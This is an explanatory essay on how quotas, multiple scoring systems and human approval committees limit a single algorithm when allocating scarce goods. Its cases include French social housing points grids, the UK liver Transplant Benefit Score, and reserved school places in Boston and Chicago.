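# How quotas, competing scores and human approval limit any single algorithm in allocation decisions

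## How scores allocate scarce goods, and what can limit them

Public bodies often have to make allocation decisions, which are choices about who receives a good when there is not enough for everyone who could use it. The good may be a donated kidney, a place at a popular school, a research grant or a subsidised flat. Many bodies now make these decisions with a score, a number given to each candidate that determines their place in a ranking. A scorer is any algorithm or person that produces a score or a yes-or-no judgment on a candidate.

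When one algorithm ranks every candidate, its errors and built-in values affect all of them. Institutions have three main ways to limit this. They can reserve shares of the good for particular groups or purposes, use more than one scoring system, or require a separate person or body to approve the result before it becomes final.

There are four views on whether such limits help. One is that an agency should build the best single score it can and follow it, since every departure gives the good to somebody with a weaker claim. Defenders of set-aside shares would use the score to choose within groups, but not to decide how much each group gets. A third group wants several scoring systems used side by side, so that one system's mistakes do not exclude a person everywhere, and a fourth relies on separate human approval. Much of the disagreement is about facts. People dispute whether different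 scoring systems make different mistakes, whether human reviewers catch an algorithm's errors or simply approve them, and how much worse the outcomes are when a limit overrides the score. The rest is about values, because people who disagree on what a good outcome is have no shared standard for judging which score is best.

### From an aim to an appeal

Suppose a city has 100 subsidised flats to let and 1,000 households that want one. This is close to the ratio in France, where Hubert (2025) counted about 384,000 lettings in 2024 against 4.07 million active applications, a rate of 9.4%, in *Tableau de bord 2024 Attributions de logements sociaux*. The rate was lower around Paris, where DRIHL's *Les attributions de logement social en 2024 en Île-de-France* reports one letting for every 14 applications.

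The city first has to choose an aim. It might want to house the people in the worst conditions, house those who have waited longest, or keep its neighbourhoods socially mixed, and a household that ranks high on one aim may rank low on another. The date of application shows how long a household has waited, but no form measures need or social mix directly. For those aims the city needs a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the outcome people care about. Months on the waiting list, for example, may track need, but they also favour people who knew early how to apply. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with an imagined society that picks its warriors by a contest at age sixteen. The children of warriors get special coaching, which may improve their contest results more than their fighting.

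Scoring turns the proxies into a number. French law requires a points system in more than 400 local territories, and these systems simply add up points. In the grid for the Pau area that CAPBP (2025) published, family violence brings 25 points, a divorce or separation brings 20, and three committee hearings without coming first bring 15. An applicant who met all three conditions would have 60 points, if the three can be counted together. Other grids are much longer. Agam's *La cotation de la demande de logement social en Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur* (2026) found between 30 and 52 criteria in each of the 18 grids it studied in the south-east of the country. National law imposes 17 of these criteria, and local authorities choose the others and set the weights. Some agencies elsewhere use a statistical model instead of a points grid, but the steps that follow are the same.

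The city then sorts the 1,000 households by score and works down the list until the flats run out. The lowest score that receives a flat is the cut-off. If the cut-off is 70 points, with 92 households above it and 20 exactly on it, eight flats remain for those 20, and the city cannot use the score to choose among them. It can break the tie by date of application or hold a partial lottery, a random draw among candidates whose scores are too close to separate. A statistical model seldom produces exact ties, but a gap of a fraction of a point may also be too small to justify preferring one household to another.

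Some households then refuse the flat they are offered, and it passes down the list. Finally, applicants can appeal against the facts behind the score or the result itself, but to do so they need to know how they stand. French applicants have a right to learn the criteria, the weights, their own score and the highest, lowest and median scores, according to logement.gouv.fr's *La cotation des demandes de logement social* (2023). A badly housed household that has waited abnormally long can also go to a mediation committee, which may recognise it as having an enforceable right to housing (DALO, from the French initials). Hubert found that households with this recognition were 2.6 times as likely as others to get a flat in 2024. Still, fewer than a quarter of them got one that year.

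### Where each limit acts

A quota, or reserve, is a fixed number or share of the good that the rules set aside for a group or purpose. It is applied after applicants are ranked and before the cut-off is set. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 applicants use wheelchairs and 12 of them have scores in the top 100. On score alone, those 12 get flats. If the city sets a quota of 30, the 30 highest-scoring wheelchair users get flats and the other 70 flats go to the highest scorers among everyone else, so 18 households that would have had a flat on score alone go without. The cut-off might then be 58 points for wheelchair users and 73 for the rest. Scores still determine who gets a flat within each group, but the city decides how many flats are reserved for wheelchair users.

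Another way to favour a group is to add a fixed number of bonus points to its members' scores, which economists call a priority. If the city adds ten points to every wheelchair user's score, it knows the size of the advantage but not how many flats wheelchair users will get, which might be 20 one year and 40 the next, depending on who applies. With a quota, the city knows the number of flats in advance but learns the gap in scores only afterwards.

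Quotas become harder to run when people qualify for more than one. Banerjee, Eichhorn and Kempe (2023), in *Allocating with Priorities and Quotas*, describe each reserved share by its size, a list of eligible people and an order among them. They require that no share give a unit to one person while somebody higher in that share's order gets nothing. They also rule out waste. Suppose one flat is reserved for wheelchair users and one for families, and Anna qualifies for both but Ben only for the wheelchair flat. If Anna takes the wheelchair flat and no other family has applied, the family flat stands empty and Ben gets no flat. Giving Anna the family flat houses them both. Banerjee and colleagues prove that every allocation meeting their conditions serves as many people as the quotas and eligibility lists allow, so respecting the order within each share leaves no extra flats empty.

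A second scorer acts earlier, on the ranking itself. The city might combine three algorithms into an ensemble by averaging their scores, which still produces one list with one cut-off. It might instead let the three vote on each household, or fill 50 flats from one algorithm's list and 50 from another's. In each case the gain depends on how much the scorers differ. If they have correlated errors, they tend to make mistakes about the same candidates, and a household that all three underrate gains nothing from the use of three algorithms.

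The same concern arises between cities. A household rejected in one city can apply in another, but if both use the same software, it may be rejected again for the same reasons. Monoculture means that all decision-makers in a field use the same algorithm, while polyculture means that they use different ones. Jain and colleagues treat monoculture as a severe bottleneck, a narrow point through which people must pass to reach many opportunities at once. Evaluating a single city's procedure will not reveal this bottleneck.

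An approval step requires a separate person or body to agree to an allocation after scoring and before it takes effect. That person or body can stop or change the result. An override is a human decision that departs from the algorithm's ranking or recommendation. Approval is compulsory in French social housing, where the housing ministry forbids local authorities to let the score select candidates or allocate flats automatically. A committee decides instead. *Les missions des commissions d'attribution des logements et d'examen de l'occupation* (logement.gouv.fr, 2023) lists its members: six representatives of the landlord, including one on behalf of the tenants; the state's local representative; the head of the intermunicipal authority; and the mayor, who has the casting vote. The committee normally compares at least three candidates for each flat and must give reasons when it refuses to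 allocate one. Some places also require reasons for departing from the scores. Agam reports that a municipality in the Sophia Antipolis area must justify a proposed order that does so.

### How often a scorer changes the result

Voting theory offers a way to compare these arrangements. A scorer is pivotal when changing its judgment, with all others fixed, would change the result. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, define a voter's influence as the fraction of all possible combinations of votes in which that voter is pivotal. The measure is usually named after John Banzhaf, an American jurist who proposed a version in 1965, although Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, trace it to Lionel Penrose's 1946 work.

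Suppose each scorer independently gives a household a yes or a no with equal probability. An algorithm that acts alone always decides the outcome, so its influence is 1. If two other scorers are added, their answers can combine in four equally likely ways: both yes, both no, or a split in either direction. Under majority rule, the algorithm decides the outcome only when the other two split, which happens in two of the four cases, so its influence is 1/2. If all three must approve, it decides the outcome only when the other two both say yes, so its influence is 1/4.

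Adding scorers reduces each one's influence only slowly. Under majority rule, each scorer has an influence of 3/8 in a group of five and about 0.27 in a group of nine. In large groups, each scorer's influence is close to √(2/(πn)), where n is the number of scorers, so a city would have to quadruple the number of scorers to halve each one's influence.

A voter's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, give the example of four voters with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes under majority rule. The voter with 2 votes can never change the outcome, while each of the others has an influence of 1/2. If a city gave a tenants' panel 2 of 29 votes and split the rest 12, 9 and 6, the panel would have no influence on the decision.

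The assumption of equal chances is convenient but unrealistic. Gelman and colleagues found that American and European election results do not fit it, and it does not fit the allocation of flats either, since only one household in ten can have one. The table adds a column in which the scorers still decide independently, but each approves a tenth of the households.

| Rule | When the algorithm is pivotal | Influence, yes and no equally likely | Influence, one yes in ten |
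|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | Always | 1 | 1 |
| One of three, majority | The other two disagree | 1/2 | 0.18 |
| One of three, unanimity | The other two both approve | 1/4 | 0.01 |

The last column implies that three independent scorers who each approve 100 of the 1,000 households would all agree on only about one, leaving about 99 flats empty. Real scorers look at the same files, so they agree far more often. But agreement also changes what the measure means. If the other two scorers agree on 95% of households, the algorithm is pivotal under majority rule only 5% of the time. If all three are near-copies, each seems to have little influence, even though their common method decides almost every case. Felsenthal and Machover therefore count people who always act together as one voter. Two identical algorithms out of three have an influence of 1 when counted that way.

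### When a formal limit changes little

Felsenthal and Machover distinguish the power that a rule alone gives a voter from the power the voter has in practice, which also depends on preferences, persuasion and pressure. They defend the coin-flip measure as a tool for designing rules, not as a description of how people behave. The two kinds of power can differ widely in an approval step.

Suppose a city's algorithm recommends households for flats and a reviewer approves or vetoes each one. Formally, both must agree, so each has an influence of 1/2. Gelman and colleagues measure a voter's power as the chance of a yes outcome when the voter votes yes, minus the chance of a yes outcome when the voter votes no. If the reviewer approves 95% of recommendations regardless of their content, a recommended household has a 95% chance of a flat and any other household has none, so the algorithm's power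 is 0.95. The reviewer can deny flats to a few households, but those flats go to the next households on the algorithm's list, so the vetoes reduce its control only slightly.

A high rate of agreement does not prove that a reviewer is deferring. A second reviewer might read every file before seeing the recommendation, be able to overrule it in either direction, and still agree with it 95% of the time. Reversing the algorithm's recommendation on any file would not change this reviewer's decision, so the algorithm's power is zero. The records of the two reviewers could look the same. To tell them apart, someone has to find out whether each reviewer's decision changes when the recommendation changes but the candidate does not.

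The French committees may be closer to the second reviewer. Landlords, state offices and local authorities told Agam in interviews that the committee's first choice rarely differs from the score's, but that members often look at the score only after ranking the candidates. They found it most useful for breaking ties. The most important selection may happen earlier, when the bodies with nomination rights choose the three households the committee can consider for a vacant flat. They look for households that suit the flat, which are not necessarily those with the most points.

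Quotas can also have no effect. Reserving ten flats for wheelchair users would change nothing in a city where 12 wheelchair users already qualify on score. Other quotas are hard to check. French law requires that a quarter of lettings from most of the social housing stock, and nearly all lettings from the state's own share, go to households with DALO recognition or another legal priority. Hubert found that DALO households received 6.3% of all lettings in 2024. This does not show a breach, because the quota also covers other priority households, which the national register does not identify. Around Paris, where DRIHL counts households with either kind of recognition, they received 34% of lettings.

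## The case for optimising one score

Defenders of a single score rely on a short proof, which assumes that the agency knows what it wants to achieve and that its score estimates how much each candidate would gain.

### Why following the ranking maximises the total

Suppose two livers are available for three patients. A patient's expected benefit is the average gain across all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. In this example, it is 9 years of life for patient A, 6 for B and 4 for C. Giving the livers to A and C yields 13 years. Giving the second liver to B instead of C loses 4 years and adds 6, which brings the total to 15, the highest possible.

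The same step works for any number of candidates. Whenever an allocation includes one person and leaves out another who would gain more, swapping the two raises the total gain by the difference. When no such swap remains, the highest-ranked candidates have the goods.

A constraint cannot improve on this, because it rules out some allocations and adds none. If a rule reserves one liver for a group in which C is the only candidate, the highest total still possible is 13 years, 2 fewer than without the rule. If it reserves one for B's group, the total stays the same, since B would have had a liver anyway. In the earlier housing example, where the quota led to cut-offs of 58 and 73 points, moving the last flat would have reduced the total benefit by almost 15 points if points measured benefit.

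The proof requires that each candidate receives one unit or none and that nobody's benefit depends on who else is served. The agency must also aim for the largest total benefit, counting a year of life the same whoever gains it. Anyone who gives extra weight to the worst-off would reject that condition, although a defender of the single score can add that weight to the score, much as the US composite allocation score adds up points for several aims. Most importantly, the scores must rank candidates by expected benefit.

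### Imprecise scores and inconsistent judges

No score measures benefit exactly, but random error alone does not defeat the argument. Suppose benefits among the candidates follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The score equals benefit plus an independent error, which also follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Half of the variation in scores is then error, and the best estimate of a candidate's benefit is

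expected benefit = score × 1 / (1 + 1) = score / 2.

A candidate who scores 3 has an expected benefit of 1.5, and one who scores 2 has an expected benefit of 1. An agency that treats the scores as expected benefits will overestimate the benefit from its top candidates. It should still choose the first candidate over the second, because halving every score leaves the order unchanged.

The error lowers the average benefit. If the agency serves the top tenth of candidates, their average benefit is about 1.24, compared with 1.75 if the agency could measure benefit exactly and 0 if it drew lots among all the candidates. The agency would need better information to recover the missing half point. Departing from the ranking would not recover it, because nobody knows which candidates scored high because of error.

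This result holds when all scores are equally reliable. If one candidate scores 3 with an error variance of 1, and another scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25, their expected benefits are 1.5 and 2, so the raw scores put them in the wrong order. Very large errors, such as misplaced decimal points, cause a similar problem because an extreme score may be a mistake. Ranking candidates by expected benefit instead of raw score corrects both problems and still produces a single ranking.

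Human judges add a further source of error. In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation between judgments that ought to be identical. They describe an insurance company whose executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%, when the median difference was 55%. Some judges are stricter than others, some weigh the same facts differently, and the same judge may decide differently on another day. A fixed formula avoids this variation because it always gives the same file the same score.

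The bell-curve example gives an estimate of the loss from this variation. Suppose assessors read the same files as the formula, and their inconsistency adds another independent error with a variance of 1. The average benefit among the top tenth then falls from 1.24 to about 1.01. A formula that used the information equally well would avoid that loss. The agency could also avoid it by averaging the marks of a large enough panel of independent assessors. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recommend such averaging where people have to judge. The noise argument therefore supports consistency, which a formula provides with little effort.

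A formula is also easier to inspect than a person's judgement. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) points out that people who reject a candidate may hide their reasons or not know them. With an algorithm, an investigator can look up which outcome the designers told it to predict and which data they used. The investigator can also change one fact in a file, such as the candidate's age, rerun the algorithm and see how the score changes. This works only if the agency keeps the records and lets somebody examine them, and the paper argues that regulation should require both.

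Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, extend the point to many decision-makers. When every firm hires from one algorithm's ranking, the results follow directly from that ranking, so discrimination may be easier to find and remove. When each firm has its own algorithm, the results also depend on how the rankings interact and which firm hires first. Hedden and Raghavan are more confident that algorithms will bring consistency than that they will reduce bias. But a formula applied consistently that is wrong about one kind of candidate will be wrong about every candidate of that kind.

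### When the score and the aim come apart

Suppose the candidates fall into two groups of equal size, each with the same spread of benefits as before, and the score is exact except that it rates everybody in one group 2 points too high. The goods go to the top tenth, about 99% of whom now come from that group. The average benefit is 1.43, higher than the 1.24 under random error. Unlike random error, this error can be corrected. An agency that knew about it could subtract the 2 points and raise the average to 1.75. The proof that constraints only lower the total applies to true expected benefit, so it doesn't hold for a score with this kind of error.

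Candidates can also change their behaviour in response to a score. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once the authorities use them for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The cases above show that the damage from using a flawed score can vary greatly. With random error, the winners benefit less than their scores suggest, but the ranking remains the best available. With systematic error, an agency that selects on the score partly selects for the error. Gaming adds a further problem because using the score changes what it measures, as coaching may have done in the imagined warriors' contest.

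Using a score does not always lead to gaming. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2020) worked out when a designer can prevent it. In their model, a candidate knows how the score works and divides limited effort between activities that improve what the agency cares about and activities that raise only the features it measures.

Suppose a school scores pupils on an exam and on coursework. An hour of study adds 6 points to each. An hour spent preparing to cheat adds 10 points to the exam alone, and an hour of copying adds 10 to the coursework alone. If only the exam counts, cheating earns 10 points an hour and study earns 6. If both count equally, study earns 12 points an hour and cheating or copying earns 10, so a pupil who cares only about the score will study.

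Now suppose that cheating and copying each become easier and add 15 points an hour. A pupil can get the 6 exam points from 0.4 hours of cheating and the 6 coursework points from 0.4 hours of copying. That takes 0.8 hours instead of one hour of study, so no choice of weights will make study worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this comparison always decides whether a designer can induce improvement, which is possible only if no mixture of other activities produces the same measured results with less effort. They also show that if any rule that rewards better measured results can induce the desired effort, some weighted sum can do so too.

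This result partly supports the case for one score, because it shows that a better choice of weights can sometimes stop gaming without any outside limit. But in some cases the agency must find new things to measure. Using many different algorithms would not clearly solve the problem. Hedden and Raghavan examine the complaint that a shared algorithm is too easy to game, and the opposite complaint that it leaves people too little room to improve their prospects. They conclude that such considerations favour a shared algorithm in some respects and separate ones in others.

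### The UK liver score

*Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* explains that most countries have ranked liver patients by urgency, partly because survival after a transplant is hard to predict. Since March 2018 the United Kingdom has instead taken the optimising approach, ranking most adults on its waiting list by the Transplant Benefit Score, which estimates how much a particular liver would add to a particular patient's survival.

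The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three aims that the health service considered. Ranking by need puts the sickest first, and ranking by utility favours those who would live longest after a transplant. Ranking by benefit combines the two by favouring those who would gain the most extra life. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the national body's current policy, a working group began in 2013 to look for the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day of registration, and a year later it recommended ranking by benefit.

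A liver from a donor who has died by brain-stem criteria is offered first to higher-priority groups, such as patients with sudden liver failure. If none of them takes it, the software usually ranks adults with chronic liver disease or liver cancer who have a suitable blood group and weigh within 20 kilograms of the donor. For each patient, it predicts survival without a transplant and survival with this liver, using 16 facts about the patient, including age, blood tests and tumour size, and six about the donor, such as age and diabetes. The score is the second prediction minus the first, so a patient's rank can change from one donor to the next. The top patient's surgeons then have 45 minutes to accept or decline.

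The original prediction models used data on 4,827 registrations and 3,484 transplants from 2006 to 2012, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's methods paper *National Liver Offering Scheme* (November 2021). In these models, each fact about a patient raises or lowers a baseline risk of death. The old allocation system had favoured the sickest patients, who left the waiting list when they got a transplant, so the raw records made waiting look safer than it was. The statisticians had to correct for this.

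Both predictions stop at five years, which matters most for young patients. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 40 years with one, while a 62-year-old would live 1 year without and 15 with. Over a lifetime, the younger patient gains 37 years and the older one 14. If only the first five years count, they gain 2 and 4 years, and the older patient gets the liver. The British Liver Trust says that everyone on the list is expected to live at least five years after a transplant. The cut-off therefore leaves out much of the difference in how long patients would live after surgery, so the score depends heavily on how soon each would die without it.

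Seven patient organisations made the same complaint in a joint submission, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). PSC is primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood. The charities said the five-year limit was set because longer-term data were lacking when the scheme was designed, and asked for more weight on later years now that such data exist. They also wanted quality of life to count. One patient, who was 39 at transplant, had waited more than three years and could not work by the second year.

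*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) is the main published criticism of how the score treats age. It found that the score gave older patients priority because it predicted that the benefit of a transplant rises with age. Some older patients who were not ill enough to meet the UK's minimum criteria for listing had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of maximising years of life. But the paper also reported that, after the score was introduced, death rates became equal across the age range and short-term deaths on the waiting list fell. The shift towards older patients therefore removed an inequality in death rates, even if the score overstated how much they would benefit.

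The system the score replaced had no national ranking. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, explains that livers went to transplant centres according to the donor's location, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that, in a simulation comparing the two systems, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and maximised years of life across the whole patient population.

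The real results are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's October 2025 *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts patients who died on the list or left it because their condition worsened.

| Outcome | Before the score | Since the score |
|---|---|---|
| Died or too ill within one year of listing | 10% to 11% | 6% to 12%, depending on the year |
| Died or too ill within two years of listing | 12% to 14% | 9% to 14%, depending on the year |
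| Patient survival one year after transplant | – | No significant difference |

The new scheme did much better than the old one in its best year, and slightly worse on the one-year measure in its worst. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the score, because the same reform replaced local offering with national offering and the pandemic disrupted the scheme for part of 2020 and 2021.

The score also determines only part of the allocation. About half of the livers offered come from donors who died after their heart stopped, and these still go to centres, which choose the patient. A random rule sends 10% of the livers that reach the main adult list to patients with "variant syndromes", whose priority depends on waiting time instead of the score. Surgeons can also turn an offer down. In the scheme's first ninety months, excluding the first wave of the pandemic, 4,419 livers went to the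 scored list, and patients named by the ranking received 2,389 of them.

### Repairing a faulty score

Defenders of a single score reply to critics that if the liver score treats young patients or cancer patients wrongly, NHS Blood and Transplant should correct it. They argue that a quota would leave the error in place and add a second distortion. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* similarly proposes ranking patients with and without liver cancer by one model of survival benefit, on a continuous scale, instead of by waiting time and yes-or-no criteria.

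Some errors can be fixed quickly. In September 2019 an untested change entered the software with an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes and altered how many patients appeared in the rankings. NHS Blood and Transplant removed it eight days later. Because the system was central, the mistake spread across the whole country, but a single correction was enough to fix it.

The cancer problem took much longer. Doctors monitoring the scheme noticed that liver cancer patients were receiving few offers, and in November 2019 the responsible committee agreed to set up a group to examine new estimates. NHS Blood and Transplant found two weaknesses in the original models. First, the models used year of registration as a factor but treated new patients as if they had joined the list in 2006, or in 2009 if they had cancer, and the predicted survival curve varied greatly with the year chosen. Second,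 few patients are still waiting after two years, so there was little data to support a five-year prediction, especially for cancer. After testing 14 versions in simulations, the group chose to assign new patients to the most recent period and replace the thin data with survival curves estimated partly from other registries.

The new estimates came into use in October 2022, nearly three years after the committee's decision. In May 2023 NHS Blood and Transplant adjusted the score again so that being a hospital inpatient no longer affected it for patients without cancer. In April 2025 PSC Support and the other charities were still asking whether the cancer correction had worked.

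Doctors cannot check the score's predicted benefit for any single patient, because they see how long the patient lives after a transplant but not how long that patient would have lived without it. They have to compare groups of patients instead, and the comparison is weakest where few similar patients go without a transplant for long.

Other complaints are about the score's aim. A longer horizon would correct the estimate of years gained, and the data for it are accumulating, but adding quality of life would change what the score is for. Survival data cannot settle how many months of life a patient's constant itching or exhaustion should outweigh. An official review moved towards including quality of life in 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a draft of that review, says the committee recommended a score based on need, using measures beyond the standard index of disease severity and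 possibly including quality of life. The committee also recommended in the draft that age should no longer enter the score unadjusted and that patients should have a way to appeal. It acknowledged that no validated tool yet exists for measuring quality of life in this setting, and that some previously agreed changes had not been implemented after more than five years.

The policy that took effect in October 2025 still included the Transplant Benefit Score. Around the end of that year, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that implementation would begin under Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford. Rowe co-authored the study that criticised the score's treatment of age.

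The British record suggests that the reply about repair is convincing for a visible fault with a known cause, such as the software error of 2019. It is weaker when the evidence needed for a correction does not exist, or when the organisation takes years to make one, because patients live with the faulty ranking until then. It does not apply when people disagree about the aim, since they will not agree on what counts as a fault. Opening the formula to outside checks would help with missing evidence and slow correction. The charities complained that the weights of the score's variables were unclear, so a single formula had not by itself provided the transparency its defenders expect.

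### When candidates can receive different amounts

Even a perfect estimate of benefit may not produce one correct ranking. The swap argument assumed that each candidate gets one unit or nothing, but many services come in levels. A homeless person may move from a basic shelter to transitional housing and then to long-term support. *Precedence-Aware Resource Allocation* (Gilster and Tang, 2026) studies cases in which a person must receive each level before the next.

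The smallest example has two people, here called Carla and David. Each level uses one unit of the budget. Carla gains 1 from the first level and another 5 from the second, while David gains 2 and then another 3. A natural way to build a priority list is to always add the most valuable next step.

| Budget | Best allocation | Total benefit | Allocation from the step-by-step list | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
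| 1 | David gets one level | 2 | David gets one level | 2 |
| 2 | Carla gets both levels | 6 | David gets both levels | 5 |
| 3 | Carla gets both, David gets one | 8 | David gets both, Carla gets one | 6 |
| 4 | Both get both levels | 11 | Both get both levels | 11 |

If there is only one unit to allocate, David should get it, but if there are two, Carla should get both, because her second unit brings a much larger gain than her first. No fixed list can produce both results, because if David is first on the list, he still gets a unit when the budget grows. Ranking people by their total gain puts Carla first, which is right for every budget except the smallest.

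How much this matters depends on the pattern of benefits. Gilster and Tang compared several rules on synthetic data with four levels of treatment. When each further level was worth less than the one before, the step-by-step list matched the best possible allocation at every budget. When each level was worth more than the last, a list that finished treating one person before starting the next was almost as good as the best allocation. Both lists did less well when benefits rose and fell irregularly between levels. In that case, averaged over all budgets, the best allocation improved on a random one by 0.21 per unit spent, against 0.14 for either list.

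These figures come from simulations in which the true benefit of every level is known. An agency would have to estimate each one, and the errors would add up. The method that beats the lists is itself an algorithm, which searches for the best combination at each budget, so the result does not favour quotas or human approval over optimisation. However, this method does not produce a stable order of priority. A person who would have received help under a smaller budget may lose it under a larger one, which would be hard to explain to somebody whose treatment had already begun. Gilster and Tang suggest recalculating only at set times, such as shift changes in a hospital, when staff know what resources they have.

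## The case for quotas alongside a score

The proof in favour of a single score assumes that the scores rank all candidates by expected benefit and that nobody's benefit depends on who else receives the good. Defenders of quotas argue that these assumptions often fail when candidates come from groups with different backgrounds.

In the earlier example, a score rates one of two equal groups 2 points too high. A quota that gives each group half of the goods raises the average benefit from 1.43 to 1.75, as much as correcting the score would. The score still orders people correctly within each group. The agency can set this quota without knowing how large the error is, but it needs to know that the two groups would benefit equally. If they would not, the equal split introduces another error.

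The mix of recipients can also matter in itself. A school may want pupils from different backgrounds because they learn from one another. The value of admitting one more pupil from a poor neighbourhood then depends on how many the school has already admitted, which can't be determined from a score based on a single pupil's file.

### Which places to fill first

Some applicants qualify for both reserved and open places, so the rules must settle which places to fill first. Economists call this the precedence order. In the earlier housing example, the city filled its 30 reserved flats first, and the 12 wheelchair users who would have qualified on score alone counted towards the 30. If the city had filled the 70 open flats first and eight of those 12 had taken one, the reserve would have added 30 more wheelchair users, for a total of 38.

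Boston faced this problem. From 1999 the city reserved half of the places at each school for children in its "walk zone", the area within walking distance, as a compromise between supporters of neighbourhood schools and supporters of wider choice. A lottery number, rather than a score, ranked children with equal claims. *Recommendation on Algorithm Processing* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2013), a presentation to the city's school committee, used the example of a school with 100 places, 100 applicants from the walk zone and 100 from outside.

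| Rule | Walk-zone children admitted | Outside children admitted |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 50 | 50 |
| 50 reserved places, filled first | 50 | 50 |
| 50 reserved places, filled last | 75 | 25 |

If the school fills the reserved places first, they go to the 50 walk-zone children with the best lottery numbers. The 50 who remain have the worst numbers in their group, so children from outside the zone get every open place. If the school fills the open places first, 25 children from each group get one, and the reserved places then go to 50 of the 75 walk-zone children still waiting.

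Boston filled most of the reserve first. Dur, Kominers and colleagues (2013), in *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston*, reran the city's assignments for 2009 to 2012 under different rules. Among applicants to the kindergarten year for four-year-olds, 46.6% got a school in their walk zone when the reserve was filled first, against 46.2% with no reserve. Filling the reserve last would have raised the figure to 54.8%, and reserving every place would have raised it to 57.4%. Moving the reserve from first to last therefore had almost three-quarters as much effect as going from no reserve to reserving every place. The published version of the study, *Reserve Design* (Dur and colleagues, 2018), shows that filling a school's reserved places later has the same kind of effect as reserving more of them.

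Pathak and Sönmez proposed alternating between reserved and open places and drawing a second lottery number for the open ones. In the simulations, this put 51.7% of the four-year-olds in walk-zone schools, almost exactly midway between the two extremes, but left slightly more children without any place. An advisory committee preferred to keep the existing rule pending further study. As Sönmez (2024) recounts in *Minimalist Market Design*, he and Pathak then testified that the rule was misleading the community, and the school committee abolished the walk-zone priority in 2013. The priority had changed only about 3% of assignments for four-year-olds, so it had given most families no real advantage.

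People often overlook the order in which reserved places are filled. A reserve filled first guarantees a group a minimum number of places, while one filled last adds to the places the group would win anyway. *Reversing Reserves* (Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez, 2020), a survey experiment with 1,013 Americans, found that people who overlooked the order failed to distinguish the two, and that this misunderstanding can lead people to support policies that serve their own interests badly.

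When people can qualify for several reserves, the order of the reserves also matters. *Overlapping Reserves without a Common Priority* (2026), which applies its theory to school choice in Chile, shows that this order can decide who gets an open place, because it changes who is left to compete for one. Overlap also complicates appeals. Banerjee and colleagues prove that when several allocations satisfy all the rules, a computer can quickly check whether any of them excludes a given person, but checking whether any includes that person is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the number of applicants grows. A rejected applicant may therefore be unable to find out whether they could have been selected under the same rules.

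### Chicago's neighbourhood tiers

Chicago's selective high schools combine a score with reserved seats. The score gives equal weight to an entrance exam, a state test and school marks. From 1980 to 2009 the city also used racial quotas that limited White enrolment. In 2010 it replaced them with a system based on where applicants live. Officials rate each of about 800 census tracts, which are small statistical areas, on six characteristics such as family income and adult education. They then sort the tracts into four tiers with similar numbers of school-age children. Tier 1 is the most disadvantaged.

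From 2013 to 2017, the years economists have studied most closely, each school filled 30% of its places by score alone and then reserved 17.5% for each of the four tiers, so each tier had its own cut-off. At Walter Payton College Prep, the most selective school, the 2017 cut-offs were 771 points out of 900 for tier 1, 846 for tier 2, 875 for tier 3 and 894 for tier 4.

Ellison and Pathak (2021), in *The Efficiency of Race-Neutral Alternatives to Race-Based Affirmative Action*, estimated the drawbacks of this system by using applications for 2013–14 to simulate who would have entered Payton under other rules. One alternative used only the score, which runs from 0 to 100. Another added 2.9 points for Black and Hispanic applicants and 1.3 points for applicants whose families were poor enough for subsidised school lunches, just enough to match the mix of pupils under the tier system.

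| Plan at Payton | Average score | Lowest score | Black or Hispanic | Low-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 99.1 | 97.1 | 21.4% | 15.0% |
| Neighbourhood tiers | 98.0 | 89.0 | 36.8% | 24.5% |
| Bonus points for individuals | 98.8 | 94.6 | 36.8% | 24.5% |

The tiers lowered the average score by 1.1 points, but the same diversity was possible with a drop of 0.3. Ellison and Pathak's main measure uses the spread of scores within a school, because they assume that pupils learn best from a curriculum matched to their level. They define the plan's efficiency as the increase in spread under the individual bonuses divided by the increase under the tiers. Efficiency was 28% at Payton and 22% at Northside, the other school they studied, so more than 70% of the added spread was avoidable.

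The cause was that the city chose whom to favour by neighbourhood tier, so the plan turned away some high-scoring pupils from poor families in better-off areas. It also admitted some pupils with scores near 94 who were neither low-income nor Black or Hispanic, and who would have needed more than 98 under the individual bonuses. A city that gave bonus points by neighbourhood would make similar mistakes, so the comparison counts against crude targeting more than against quotas.

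How much the lost points matter is less certain. Ellison and Pathak found that scores near the top strongly predict later results. On a scale they built from college-level exams, pupils with an entry score of 99 earned about 11 points and those with 98 earned about 8. The optimising argument depends on high scorers gaining the most from a place at Payton, but these results show only that they do well.

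### Quotas, bonus points and a bonus that shrinks

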